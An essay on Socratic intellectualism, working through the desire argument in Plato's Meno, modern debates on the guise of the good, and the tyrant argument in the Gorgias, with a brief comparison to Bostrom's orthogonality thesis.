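# Socratic intellectualism and the claim that knowing the good makes an agent good

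## What Socrates claimed and which thesis it would deny

Socratic intellectualism is the view that virtue is knowledge and that no one errs willingly. It is named after Socrates as he appears in Plato's early dialogues. The first claim means that being just or brave consists in understanding something, roughly as being a doctor consists in understanding medicine. The second means that all wrongdoing comes from ignorance. People who do wrong have mistaken something bad for something good, and would have acted otherwise had they known better.

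Most people find this hard to believe. A man who cheats his brother out of an inheritance seems to know quite well that he is doing wrong, but not to care. If Socrates was right, the man does wrong because he fails to understand something. He would then need teaching more than punishment, a consequence that Socrates draws at his own trial, according to *Plato’s Shorter Ethical Works*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It would also follow that nobody who fully understood the good could have bad ends.

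### Where the claims come from

Socrates left no writings, and most of the evidence for his views comes from Plato's early dialogues, mostly short works in which Socrates questions people who think they know what courage or piety is. Barney, in *Plato on the Desire for the Good*, gathers the passages behind the second claim. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates suggests that people never continue what they are doing once they know or believe that they could take a better course. In the *Meno* he argues that no one wants what is bad, and in the *Gorgias* that someone whose action turns out to do him no good has done what he saw fit but not what he wanted. This last point explains his odd use of "willingly" (*hekōn*). For Socrates, to act willingly is to do what one really wants, so a tyrant who signs a death warrant without hesitation may still be acting unwillingly.

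The evidence for the first claim is patchier. In the *Laches*, the *Charmides* and the first book of the *Republic*, Socrates and his partners try and fail to define courage, temperance and justice, although Wolfsdorf (2020), in *The Ethical Philosophy of the Historical Socrates*, observes that all three discussions tend towards defining the virtue as a state of knowledge. The *Meno* contains an argument for the claim. Virtue must be beneficial, and only wisdom always benefits its owner (money can do harm when used badly). *Socrates on Goods and Happiness* summarises the conclusion as being that virtue must be wisdom in whole or in part. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates defines courage as knowledge of what to fear and what not to fear. Yet in the *Laches* he rejects nearly the same definition because it fails to distinguish courage from the other virtues.

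Xenophon states most of the view in two short paragraphs of *Memorabilia*, his recollections of Socrates. Someone asks whether people who know what they ought to do but do the opposite are both wise and vicious. Socrates answers that they are unwise as well as vicious, because everyone chooses, from the options open to them, the one they think benefits them most. He adds that justice and every other virtue is wisdom, because people who know what is beautiful and good "will never choose anything else", and people who don't know it fail to do it even when they try.

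This supports Plato's account less than it seems to, because the followers of Socrates drew on one another's writings and so are not independent witnesses where they agree. Xenophon also does not hold to the view consistently. A few lines earlier, his Socrates says that some souls are naturally braver than others, and that learning and practice add to natural bravery. Wolfsdorf notes that Xenophon accepts that people can act against what they know, and therefore values self-mastery alongside wisdom.

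Aristotle, born some fifteen years after the trial, attributes both claims to Socrates himself. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, he reports that Socrates took all the virtues to be kinds of knowledge, so that a person comes to know justice and to be just at the same moment, just as anyone who has learned geometry is a geometer. Aristotle thinks this is why Socrates asked what virtue is and not how it comes about. In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says Socrates was right that the virtues require prudence, meaning good practical judgement, but wrong to think that they are all forms of it. He discusses the second claim in Book 7, where he reports that Socrates thought it would be strange if a person had knowledge and something else could "drag it around like a slave". Aristotle objects that this view "plainly contradicts the observed facts".

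It is uncertain how much of this the historical Socrates believed, a difficulty scholars call the Socratic problem. Writers of Socratic dialogues were free to invent, and they used Socrates to explore their own ideas. Aristotle reached Athens only in 367 BCE and could have found most of what he credits to Socrates in Plato. The classicist Gregory Vlastos proposed that Plato's early dialogues contain one coherent philosophy, different from that of the later ones, and that it is the philosophy of the real Socrates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Socrates, this model was dominant until the mid-1990s, and according to Wolfsdorf, most leading specialists now reject it. Wolfsdorf himself accepts only that Socrates thought some kind of knowledge necessary for living well, and that there is some reason to believe he counted at least some of the virtues as states of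 knowledge. Neither point implies that knowledge is *enough* to make a person act well. As far as anyone can show, that stronger claim belongs to the character Socrates in Plato and the similar one in Xenophon.

Even the views of Plato's Socrates are hard to pin down. His usual method, the elenchus, is a form of cross-examination in which the partner must answer according to his own beliefs. Socrates then shows that those answers conflict with the partner's opening statement. The premises may have no support beyond the partner's agreement. So when Socrates denies in the *Protagoras* that anyone acts against knowledge, he may be drawing out what follows from the view of Protagoras, a paid teacher who says that virtue can be taught, without accepting it himself. Scholars still dispute this. The dispute matters for what Socrates believed, but much less for whether the argument is good, since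 the premises are true or false whoever put them forward.

### Virtue, happiness, craft and weakness of will

Translators use "virtue" for the Greek word *aretē*, which means excellence. Greeks applied it to any excellence that leads to success. Socrates means the excellence of a person, above all justice, courage, temperance, piety and wisdom, and he thinks it is to the soul what health is to the body. Readers who take "virtue" to mean self-denial will find his claims stranger than they are.

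*Eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness", is a life that goes well for the person living it, not a mood. *Plato's Ethics* (2003), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as the highest aim of conduct for Plato and most other ancient philosophers, and the virtues as the dispositions or skills a person needs to reach it. The word had once suggested the favour of a god or guardian spirit (*daimōn*). By the late fifth century, Wolfsdorf finds, prose writers mostly used it for wellbeing in general and tended to picture wellbeing as wealth. Socrates was poor, and comic playwrights mocked him for it. In Xenophon, a man named Antiphon tells him that a slave made to live as he does would desert his master. Socrates replies that Antiphon takes happiness to be luxury, whereas having no wants is divine and having few comes next. The two men use the word in the same sense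 but disagree about which life it fits. Socratic intellectualism depends on the possibility that people can all want their lives to go well and still be badly wrong about what that involves.

A craft (*technē*) is expert knowledge that one person can teach another, such as medicine or navigation. Experts should be able to name their teachers and students, show that they have mastered the whole of a definite field, and say what their craft aims at, as medicine aims at health. Socrates often treats virtue as if it were a craft of living well. The comparison makes his first claim easier to accept, because someone who has learned building is thereby a builder. It also somewhat supports the second, since competent professionals do their work properly whatever mood they are in. But Socrates seriously doubts that anyone can teach virtue, and many scholars now think he uses the comparison only to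 refute people who claim to teach it.

*Akrasia* ("weakness of will" or "lack of self-control") is acting against what one knows or judges to be best. An example is a patient who pours another drink knowing that it will ruin his liver. Socrates accepts that people do wrong under the pull of pleasure or passion, but he rejects the usual explanation that pleasure has overcome their knowledge. He holds that no one who really has the relevant knowledge does wrong in this way. This sets a very high standard for knowledge, at least as high as the standard for a craft.

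### The argument in three premises

Readers have to piece the full argument together from several dialogues. Barney summarizes its core as the claim that if everyone desires the good, and if virtue is what is really good for us, then moral knowledge is enough for virtuous action and only ignorance can cause wrongdoing. With one more assumption made explicit, about the power of knowledge over the rest of the soul, the argument runs as follows.

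1. **The desire premise.** Everyone wants what is good for them, and no one wants what is bad for them as such.
2. **The strength premise.** Whoever knows which available act is best does it, since nothing in the soul overpowers knowledge.
3. **The benefit premise.** Acting virtuously is always best for the agent, and acting unjustly always harms the agent.

Therefore whoever knows the good acts virtuously.

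Throughout the argument, "good" and "best" mean good and best *for the agent*. Barney warns that "good" in the desire premise does not mean morally good, and that "evil" is a misleading translation of its opposite. If the meaning changed between the first premise and the third, the argument would fail.

Suppose a magistrate can either convict an innocent man and pocket a share of his estate or let him go, and she knows which would be better for her. She wants what is good for her (the desire premise). Neither greed nor fear can stop her from doing what she knows is better (the strength premise), so she does it. The better course is the just one (the benefit premise), so she lets the man go. The reasoning relies on nothing about her except her knowledge, so it holds for anyone who has the same knowledge. The argument is valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true.

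Strictly as worded, the second and third premises yield the conclusion without the first. But the only reason given for the strength premise is that nothing overpowers knowledge, and a person who knows the road to Larissa will not set out unless she wants to get there. Without the desire premise to supply that motive, the magistrate might know exactly what would make her life go well and not care whether it does.

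Without the strength premise, akrasia is possible again. The magistrate can know that letting the man go is best for her, want what is best for her, and still convict him because the money is in front of her. Dropping the benefit premise instead leaves only prudential intellectualism, the view that no one knowingly does what is worse for themselves. That may be true, but a magistrate who knew that convicting the innocent man would benefit her would still convict him. To reach moral intellectualism, the view that no one who knows what is just and good does injustice, Socrates has to show that justice always benefits the just person.

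The knowledge in the conclusion therefore covers more than right and wrong as people ordinarily understand them. Someone could be sure that an act is unjust but falsely believe that it will make her happy. Her doing it would be consistent with the argument, since she is ignorant of what is good for her. The cheating brother is probably like this.

Modern scholars often state the view in terms of belief. *Socratic Motivational Intellectualism* (2024) defines it as the view that we always do what we believe is the best thing we can do for ourselves, given the options. This is stronger than the strength premise, and stronger than the argument needs, because it also rules out acting against a mistaken belief. Interpreters also disagree about what we fundamentally desire. Rowe, in *Socrates on Reason, Appetite and Passion*, distinguishes a reading on which we desire what we think will turn out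 best for us from one on which we have a permanent desire for what really is best. The two readings differ greatly for a person with false beliefs, but the conclusion holds on either, because the act that seems best to a person who knows the good is also the act that is best.

### The orthogonality thesis

This conclusion appears to contradict the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom presents in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper about what artificial agents might want. The thesis is that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and the axes are orthogonal in that a position on one does not fix the position on the other. So more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. One of Bostrom's examples is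 a mind whose only basic aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold complex motivations, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent is intelligent to the degree that it is good at working out what will happen and how to get what it wants, whatever that is.

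If the Socratic premises held for every possible agent, no such sand-counter could exist. The desire premise would give every agent one final goal, its own good, and the other two premises would ensure that any agent who knew enough pursued that goal by acting justly. But Socrates is talking about knowledge of what is good, while Bostrom is talking about skill in reaching goals, so their positions conflict only if enough of that skill would bring the knowledge with it.

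## The premise that everyone desires the good, in Plato's Meno

Socrates' most direct argument that everyone desires the good takes up about a page of Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Meno, a young aristocrat and pupil of the orator Gorgias, is trying to say what virtue is. His third attempt, taken from a poet, is that virtue is desiring fine things and being able to get them. Socrates gets him to agree that anyone who desires fine things desires good things, and then asks whether there is anyone who doesn't desire good things.

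### Three kinds of people who seem to want bad things

Meno thinks that some people desire bad things. Socrates asks whether these people mistake the bad things for good ones or know that they are bad, and Meno says that there are people of both kinds. The two agree that desiring a thing means wanting to have it. Socrates then asks whether those who knowingly desire bad things think the things will benefit them or know they will cause them harm. Meno again says there are some of each. That leaves three kinds of people, and Socrates argues that none of them really desires what is bad.

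Socrates begins with those who know that a thing is bad but think it will benefit them. Meno admits, when pressed, that such people don't really know that it is bad, because if they expect to gain by having it, they think it good. Wolfsdorf (2006), in *Desire for Good in Meno 77B2-78B6*, suggests that Meno first thought otherwise because he was picturing people who know that the best sort of people look down on something but who believe that it pays. The brother who cheats over an inheritance fits this description, since he knows that others look down on his conduct and expects to profit from it.

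So he belongs with the people who mistake bad things for good ones. *Socrates on Weakness of Will*, a set of teaching notes by Haslanger, gives the example of someone who wants to eat a quiche made from mushrooms she picked in the woods, not knowing they are poisonous. Socrates says that such people desire what they supposed to be good, though it is bad, and therefore "are really desiring the good". Meno agrees, a little warily, and scholars have long argued about the claim.

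The last group consists of people who know that what they want will harm them. Socrates gets Meno to agree that people are miserable to the extent that they are harmed, and that miserable people are unhappy. When Socrates asks whether anyone wants to be miserable and unhappy, Meno can't think of anyone who does, and he concludes that nobody desires what is bad.

Little of this would have shocked a Greek audience, to whom acting against one's own interest already seemed to require a special explanation. Barney points out that when the warrior Glaucus swaps gold armour for bronze in the *Iliad*, Homer explains that the gods had taken away his wits. Gorgias, Meno's teacher, wrote a speech in which the hero Palamedes says that people always act either to gain some profit or to escape a loss.

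If everyone desires good things, that desire cannot be what sets virtuous people apart, since few people are virtuous, and so the first half of Meno's definition fails. Socrates says that no one is better than anyone else in this respect, so any superiority must lie in the ability to get good things. Meno agrees, and explains that by good things he means health, wealth, gold and silver, and public honours and offices. The second half of the definition soon fails too, because Meno concedes that a man who gets gold unjustly shows vice, and that a man who goes without it because he could only get it unjustly shows virtue.

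Socratic intellectualism depends more on the first failure than on the second. If good and bad people want the same thing, they must differ in some other way, and an obvious candidate is how well they judge what is good. Wolfsdorf takes this to be the real point of the passage, although Socrates speaks here only of ability.

### Good for the person who gets it

The argument works only if "good" means good for the person who gets the thing, as it does in the desire premise. An embezzler can think theft will benefit him while knowing that it is morally bad, but not while knowing that it is bad *for him*. Haslanger finds it much less plausible that no one desires what they judge morally bad than that no one desires what they judge harmful to themselves, because people care about things besides morality.

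This makes the premise easier to accept but also limits what it can prove. According to Barney, Socrates and Meno share only formal connections: good things benefit people, and benefits contribute to happiness. People can accept these and still disagree completely about which things are good. Meno thinks gold and high office are good, and the passage neither shows that he is wrong nor gives him a reason to be just.

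### What seems good and what is good

The disputed step concerns people who mistake bad things for good ones, such as a woman who takes a bad quiche for a good meal. Barney distinguishes two accounts of what she wants. On the appearance reading, people desire whatever seems good to them, so she wants the quiche. On the reality reading, people desire only what is in fact good, so she doesn't want the quiche, even if she says she does.

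The philosopher Gerasimos Santas compared a person who desires something bad, believing it to be good, to a diner who wants pepper but reaches for the salt by mistake. Pepper is the intended object of her action and salt is the actual object. A friend might say "You don't want that!" and in one sense be right, but the diner did reach for the salt, and something made her do it.

When Socrates says that people who mistake bad things for good ones really desire the good, he seems to count only the intended object of their desire. Barney objects that Socrates gives no argument for doing so. Oedipus wanted to marry Queen Jocasta and certainly did not want to marry his mother, but they were the same woman. In some contexts, it would be true and informative to say that he wanted to marry his mother.

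Terry Penner and Christopher Rowe defend the reality reading. Penner argues that parents want what is best for their children, and that only a very obtuse parent would assume this must be whatever the parent *thinks* is best. He sees no reason why it should be different with what people want for themselves. Wolfsdorf shows how strange the result can be. Suppose that marrying an heiress would make John truly happy, and that he proposes to Mary in the false belief that she is one. On Penner's view, John does not want to marry Mary.

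Wolfsdorf defends the appearance reading, at least for this passage. Socrates is the first to bring up people who mistake bad things for good, and the idea doesn't trouble him. He is surprised by Meno's belief that people want things they know to be bad. He also says outright that the things desired by those who mistake bad for good are in fact bad, which would be an odd remark if he thought they did not desire them.

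Barney thinks that Plato intends both readings. Meno had explicitly counted people who mistake bad things for good among those who desire bad things, so Socrates doesn't refute him just by pointing out that the things seem good to them. But taken at full strength, the reality reading makes it hard to explain why the woman eats the quiche. Barney therefore treats it as a clarification of the appearance reading. A person who desires something is trying to get what is really valuable, much as a person who believes something is trying to get at what is true. Someone who believes that a bridge is safe isn't satisfied with its seeming safe. Similarly, the woman wants a meal that is good, not one that only seems good, and if it poisons her, she has failed by her own standard.

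Barney supports this with a passage from the *Republic*, where Socrates says that many people are content with what merely passes for just, but nobody is content with what merely passes for good. She also contrasts Plato with the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that "good" is just the name each person gives to whatever he desires. Plato thinks people desire a thing because they already think it good, and they can be wrong about that.

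Her solution may be too weak to support what Socrates says elsewhere about the tyrant who does not do what he wants. But it is enough for the argument from knowledge to virtue, because if desires depend on judgements of value, correcting the judgement should correct the desire. Chapman and Sandis (2018), in *Music to the Ears of Weaklings*, describe how this would work. A person wants a thing under some favourable description and stops wanting it once she sees that it is harmful. Once the woman learns about the mushrooms, she will stop wanting the quiche, but a fact she hasn't noticed won't change her desire.

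They doubt, however, that this happens through prudential reasoning. They argue that in the *Meno* a sense of shame makes people stop seeing the things they pursue as worth pursuing, and that it does so without any reasoning. If so, a person may need more than a sound argument to see what is good for her.

### Whether wanting differs from desiring

For most of the argument Socrates uses the Greek verb *epithumein*, usually translated as "desire", but when he asks whether anyone wants to be unhappy, he switches to *boulesthai*, "want" or "wish". Some scholars, including Rachana Kamtekar and Roslyn Weiss, conclude that he has two attitudes in mind, and that people can desire bad things but can want only good ones. Devereux, whom Chapman and Sandis quote, compares this kind of wanting to knowing. Just as nobody can know something false, nobody can want, in this sense, something that is not good.

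This would make the premise very hard to refute. Socrates could say that a gambler who longs for one more bet desires it but does not want it. But the argument against Meno would then fail, because Meno defined virtue in terms of *desiring* and could accept that nobody *wants* bad things while keeping his definition. Instead he gives it up, and Socrates restates it with the other verb as if the meaning were the same. Barney therefore thinks that the two words differ only in connotation, and she notes that Plato also alternates between them in the *Symposium*. Wolfsdorf agrees, adding that Socrates is still using *epithumein* when he explains that desiring a thing means wanting to have it.

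One sentence favours the split. Just after getting Meno to agree that nobody wants to be unhappy, Socrates asks what misery is if not desiring bad things and getting them, and he uses *epithumein* for "desiring". Kamtekar takes this as evidence that people do desire bad things. Wolfsdorf thinks Socrates is being ironic and inverting Meno's definition of virtue. Barney sees no conflict, because people do desire bad things that they believe are good, and are miserable when they get them.

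### Wanting what one knows will hurt

In the *Meno*, Socrates argues that because no one wants to be miserable, no one wants what they know will make them miserable. This seems to rule out the case of a man who telephones his former wife at midnight, wanting to make the call but not the days of misery he knows will follow. Barney objects that Socrates assumes people who don't want an effect don't want its cause. She considers this at best a rule for desiring rationally, which people sometimes break.

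Socrates could answer that people have only one basic desire, for happiness, and want everything else as a means to it. The call would then lose its appeal as soon as the man at the telephone saw where it led. Barney doubts that Plato holds this view, because the things on Meno's list attract people directly, often without any thought of their long-term welfare. She takes Plato to mean only that nobody desires a thing without seeing something valuable in it, such as pleasure, honour or freedom. The man sees some comfort in hearing a familiar voice. On this reading, people can have self-destructive desires.

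The weaker version is more believable, but it relies more on the strength premise. The man knows that the call is bad for him overall and is still drawn to it, so his knowledge competes with that attraction. The *Meno* doesn't settle which of the two determines what he does.

The argument has another gap, because sorting people into three groups supports only the negative half of the desire premise, that no one wants what is bad for them as such. Someone who wanted nothing would never want anything bad, but wouldn't want anything good either. Barney observes that Plato treats the two halves as interchangeable, and that no text of his says people always desire what they believe to be good. A banquet guest, for example, may think highly of the fish but have no appetite for it by the fifteenth course. Yet the argument needs the positive half to give the magistrate a motive for acting on what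 she knows.

Tenenbaum (2013), in the encyclopedia article *Guise of the Good*, gives a reason to think that judging something good normally has some power to move a person to pursue it. If someone takes the earlier train because she judged it better overall, that judgement explains her choice, without our having to add that she also felt a strong urge towards the earlier train. Depression may be an exception. As Tenenbaum reports, Michael Stocker argued in 1979 that a depressed person can judge things good and not be moved to pursue them at all.

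### The guise of the good

The Socratic premise has a descendant in modern philosophy called the guise of the good. Tenenbaum defines it as the view that people see whatever they desire or pursue as good in some way. According to a review of his *Appearances of the Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, most of the Western tradition supports the thesis, from the Socratic paradox to Kant, but it now survives mainly in weakened forms.

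Defenders of this premise usually begin with desires that make no sense. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, though he has no purpose for it and sees nothing attractive in it. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios. Unless he sees something good in having the radios on, it is hard to understand this disposition as a desire or as a reason for doing anything.

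The modern thesis, the guise of the good, is broader than the Socratic one, because "good in some way" need not mean good for the agent. Suppose a woman gives a kidney to a stranger, believing that this is an excellent thing to do and that it will leave her worse off. Her case is compatible with the guise of the good, but it looks like a counterexample to Socrates' thesis unless he can show that her generosity benefits her and that at some level she thinks so. The discussion with Meno doesn't address such cases, since Meno has agreed that to desire something is to want to have it.

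Other cases pose a problem for both views. Stocker pointed out that people sometimes want things because they think them worthless or bad. In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) built on this point to argue against the parallel between desire and belief, on which Barney later based her reading of Plato.

Believing, assuming and fantasising all involve treating something as true. Velleman argues that belief is distinctive because people adjust their beliefs, unlike their fantasies, to the evidence. Wanting, wishing and hoping all involve treating something as to be brought about. If wanting were like belief, people would adjust their wants to what is really worth bringing about, but Velleman sees no sign that they do. He thinks wanting is distinctive because people want only what seems attainable, though they can wish for the impossible.

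Velleman looks for perverse cases to test whether desire aims at the good as belief aims at the truth. Nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", because that would mean believing something they regard as false. If desire aimed at the good in the same way, it would be just as impossible to want something under the description "bad". But Velleman thinks people in silly, self-destructive or despairing moods do want things under that description. He imagines a man in despair who smashes his crockery *because* doing so is worthless, and who wouldn't do it if he thought it would make him feel better.

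Anscombe had already considered Milton's Satan, a perverse agent who says "Evil be thou my Good". She thought we could ask even him what is good about evil, and he could answer that it keeps his will free. Barney uses this reply to defend Plato, since liberty is a familiar value even when Satan pursues it. Velleman objects that this makes him "a rather sappy Satan", because someone who chooses evil for the sake of liberty and glory is still pursuing good things.

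A defender can still say that smashing plates seems *fitting* to the man in despair, and Velleman himself allows that it makes sense to the man in that mood. But if this is enough to make it "good in some way", then "good" may cover whatever anyone happens to want. Tenenbaum presents this charge as a dilemma: if "good" means something specific, such as pleasure or knowledge, it is false that all action aims at it, and if it means whatever people aim at, the thesis is trivial. He cites Philip Clark's suggestion that the idea of a good life can be broad enough for everyone to aim at one without being empty. Barney answers that Plato is claiming an order of explanation between desire and the good, and that Hobbes, who reversed that order, denied something substantial. She is right that the claim has content, but this does not settle whether it is true of the man smashing plates.

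Another response is to give up the word "good". Gregory contrasts the usual thesis with what he calls the guise of reasons, on which people want to do only what they believe they have reason to do, and he suggests that Velleman accepts something like it. This better fits the case of the man who smashes crockery in despair. Socrates could not easily adopt it, though, because his argument depends on people wanting what *benefits* them, and the man doesn't think his reason for smashing plates has anything to do with his benefit.

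Tenenbaum's own reply is that desires are appearances of the good rather than beliefs about it. His example, from Gary Watson, is a losing squash player who feels an urge to hit his opponent with his racket. The player doesn't believe that hitting him would be good in any way, but it *looks* good to him for a moment, much as the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. This comparison alone doesn't account for small children and animals, who want things without having any idea of what is worth wanting. Tenenbaum adds that a thing can appear good to a creature with no concept of goodness, because what makes it appear good is the kind of attitude desire is, rather than a thought containing the word "good".

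Of all the replies, this one handles the counterexamples best but fits Socrates' view least. In the *Meno*, people desire what they *believe* to be good, so teaching them the truth should be enough to change what they want. But an appearance can persist after the belief is corrected. If desires are like the lines in the illusion, a person could know exactly what is good for her and still feel drawn to something else.

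## Why the tyrant lacks power, in Plato's Gorgias

In the *Meno*, Socrates says that people who mistake bad things for good ones really desire the good. In the *Gorgias* (466a–468e), he applies a similar idea to tyrants and concludes that a man who can have anyone he chooses put to death may have no great power.

Socrates is arguing with Polus, a young follower of Meno's teacher Gorgias. Gorgias has claimed that the greatest good is the ability to persuade juries, councils and assemblies. Socrates thinks that rhetoric is not a craft but a branch of flattery. He says rhetoric is to justice as fancy cooking is to medicine, because it aims at what pleases people and ignores what is best for them. Polus protests that orators have the greatest power in their cities. He says that, like tyrants, they execute whomever they want, and banish people or seize their belongings as they see fit.

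Socrates replies that orators and tyrants do whatever they think best, but "they do just about nothing they want to", and that Polus has confused the two. Polus calls this outrageous.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

Brown and Shaw, in *Socrates and Coherent Desire*, find that by this stage Socrates has drawn four claims out of Polus:

1. Power is the ability to do what one wants.
2. Doing what one wants is the same as doing what one thinks best.
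3. Doing what one thinks best without intelligence is bad for the person who does it.
4. Power is good for the person who has it.

Together, the first two claims imply that power is the ability to do what one thinks best. A fool can have that ability, but by the third claim it will harm him, so his power is not good for him.

Polus admires orators because he thinks their power makes their lives go well. A modern reader might deny that power is always good for its owner, as Socrates does in other dialogues, but Wolfsdorf (2008), in *Gorgias 466a4–468e5*, argues that neither Polus nor Socrates is stating a general truth about power here. On this reading, Socrates is only spelling out what Polus means by praising power, and he need not deny that some orators can sway a crowd.

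Polus could also say that orators are intelligent, so that the third claim doesn't apply to them. Socrates invites him to prove it, which would mean showing that orators have an expert's knowledge of what is good and bad, not just cleverness. Polus doesn't try, and Brown and Shaw suggest that he thinks this knowledge is easy to acquire.

Socrates rejects the second claim, that doing what one wants is the same as doing what one thinks best.

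### Medicine, sea voyages and executions

Socrates begins with people who take medicine on a doctor's orders. They want to be healthy, not to swallow the medicine and suffer for it. Merchants who go to sea want the wealth the voyage will bring, not its danger and trouble. Polus agrees that whenever people do one thing for the sake of another, what they want is the other thing.

Socrates then sorts everything into good, bad and intermediate. Wisdom, health and wealth are good, and their opposites are bad. Sitting, walking and sailing are intermediate, as are sticks and stones, because they are sometimes good, sometimes bad and sometimes neither. He argues that we do intermediate things for the sake of good ones. We walk because we think it better to walk, and we stand still for the same reason. Killing, banishing and confiscating are intermediate too, since we do them only because we suppose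 that doing them will be better for us. The words "for us" first appear here in the Greek. Heinemann, in *Grg. 466A-468E (Zeyl's tr.)*, doubts that they add anything to the meaning of "good", because if they did, Socrates would be deceiving Polus.

It follows that nobody wants to kill or banish people for its own sake. We want to do these things if they are beneficial, and we don't want to if they are harmful. Now suppose a tyrant has a man killed, thinking that this is better for himself when it is actually worse. The tyrant has done what he saw fit, but Socrates asks whether he has done what he wanted. Polus says no only after Socrates presses him for an answer. Polus then has to admit that such a tyrant does not have great power, if great power is something good.

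The classicist Kevin McTighe accuses Socrates of contradicting himself by first saying that people don't want the things they do as means, and soon afterwards that they do want them when they are beneficial. Wolfsdorf seems right to answer that the merchant wants the voyage as a means, so long as it leads to money, but not as an end. Brown and Shaw add that the end need not be a separate result, since someone who returns a friend's weapons in order to help him may be helping him in that very act. This matters later because Socrates thinks that acting justly is itself one of the ends people want.

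### The case of Archelaus

Polus is unconvinced and says Socrates would surely envy a man who could kill or imprison anyone he saw fit. Socrates asks him to imagine Socrates in a crowded marketplace with a dagger hidden under his arm, announcing that he has just acquired a tyrant's power because anyone he sees fit to kill will die on the spot. By that standard, everyone in Athens has great power, since anyone could burn down a house or the dockyards. Polus admits that this isn't great power, because the city would surely punish the man with the dagger. His admission implies that doing as one sees fit counts as power only when it turns out well for the person doing it.

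Polus needs an example of someone who got away with wrongdoing, and he chooses Archelaus, the ruler of Macedon. Archelaus was the son of King Perdiccas and a slave woman who belonged to the king's brother Alcetas, so by law he was Alcetas' slave. As Polus tells it, Archelaus invited Alcetas and his son to stay, got them drunk, drove them off at night in a carriage and murdered them both. He then threw his half-brother, the rightful heir, a boy of about seven, into a well and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose. Archelaus is now king, and Polus says sarcastically that, according to Socrates, he must be the most wretched man in Macedon.

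The earlier argument also applies to Archelaus, though neither Socrates nor Polus makes the connection. Drowning the boy was an intermediate act, which Archelaus did because he thought he would be better off as king. He did what he saw fit, but he did what he wanted only if he really is better off. Polus thinks he obviously is. Socrates says he can't tell whether Archelaus is happy, because he has never met him, and that he couldn't tell with the king of Persia either, because happiness depends on education and justice. But he says Archelaus is wretched if he is unjust. In that case, the murders left Archelaus worse off, and he did not do what he wanted.

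This verdict depends on the claim that injustice harms the unjust person, which Socrates has to defend separately. Brown and Shaw therefore find that the passage about wanting shows, on its own, only that tyrants fail to get what they want whenever their killings and confiscations don't bring the good they were after. A tyrant who had a rival killed and really was better off for it would have done what he wanted.

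Socrates also makes the stronger claim that tyrants have the *least* power of anyone in the city. Brown and Shaw explain that most people avoid serious injustice, if only because they fear punishment. Tyrants and successful orators have much less to fear, so they commit more injustice. If nobody really wants to act unjustly, the people who are freest to do so do the least of what they want.

### Doing wrong unwillingly

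Much later in the dialogue (509e), Socrates draws a general conclusion while talking to Callicles, who admires the strong more openly than Polus does. He asks how people can protect themselves against suffering wrong and against doing it. Callicles agrees that wishing not to suffer wrong is not enough, because preventing it takes power. Socrates then asks whether wishing is enough to avoid doing wrong. He reminds Callicles that the earlier argument forced Polus and himself to agree that no one does wrong because he wants to, and that all who do wrong do it unwillingly.

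Polus does not say outright that people do wrong unwillingly, but it follows from two things he concedes: that people do not want what is bad for them, and that injustice is the worst thing for the soul that has it. On this view, Archelaus committed his murders unwillingly in Socrates' sense, even though he planned them and nobody forced him.

If even wrongdoers don't want to do wrong, then not wanting to isn't enough to prevent it. Socrates infers that people also need "a certain power or art", where "art" translates *technē*, a craft. This connects the argument about tyrants to the claim that virtue is knowledge, because the wrongdoer has the right basic wish but lacks expertise. Callicles agrees only to let Socrates finish, so his assent adds little support.

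### Whether "good" changes its meaning

The main objection is that Socrates shifts from what people think is good to what is in fact good. When Polus agrees that merchants sail for the sake of wealth, and that people kill because they suppose it better for them, he is agreeing about what these people have in mind. Yet Socrates concludes that the tyrant fails to do what he wants because his act is in fact bad, whatever he had in mind. Brown and Shaw trace this shift through an ambiguous sentence about wanting to banish people if it is beneficial. This is again the conflict between the appearance and reality readings of desire. If Archelaus wanted what he thought good, then he did what he wanted when he drowned the boy. Polus can fairly ask why anyone should believe that Archelaus wanted only what was good in fact.

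Penner, who holds the reality reading, takes literally the conclusion that the tyrant does not do what he wants. He adds that an action includes its consequences. Archelaus wanted a killing that led to a happy life, but the killing he carried out led to a wretched one, so it was not the action he wanted. Brown and Shaw ask why the same should not be true of thinking something best. If what a man wants depends on the facts and not just on his beliefs, perhaps what he thinks best does too. But then the tyrant isn't doing what he thinks best either, and Socrates insists that he is. If only wants depend on the facts in this way, Penner needs to explain why.

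Heda Segvic suggests that Socrates is introducing a special sense of "want" that we sometimes need but have no word for. In this sense, a person wants to do something only if her wanting it is linked to her recognising that it is good. It is not enough for her to believe that it is good and happen to be right. Segvic compares this to perception, where having an image of a ship in one's mind counts as seeing a ship only if the ship produced the image in the right way. Archelaus could not want the murders in this sense, because there was nothing good in them for him to recognise.

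Wolfsdorf finds no sign in the passage that Socrates is using "want" in an unusual sense. Another difficulty is that Socrates tells Polus that people want to banish someone if doing so is beneficial, but doesn't add that they must have recognised the benefit. And recognition in the ordinary sense would not rule out wrongdoing, since a husband can recognise that he ought to be faithful and have an affair anyway. Wolfsdorf (2010), reviewing Segvic's essays in *From Protagoras to Aristotle*, explains that she therefore has in mind a much richer kind of knowledge, which already includes certain desires and feelings. That comes close to making the strength premise true by definition.

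Roslyn Weiss accepts that this part of the argument is invalid. She thinks Socrates is trying to cure Polus of the harmful belief that it is good to be able to kill, confiscate and banish, and that he can't lead Polus away from it in small steps without committing the fallacy. Weiss (2006), in *The Socratic Paradox and Its Enemies*, later treated the Socratic paradoxes in general as weapons against sophists who thought that only fools are just. She may well be right about why Socrates argues as he does, but he seems to mean the conclusion when he appeals to it again in front of Callicles. And if the argument is only a remedy for Polus, it gives nobody else a reason to think that wrongdoing is unwilling.

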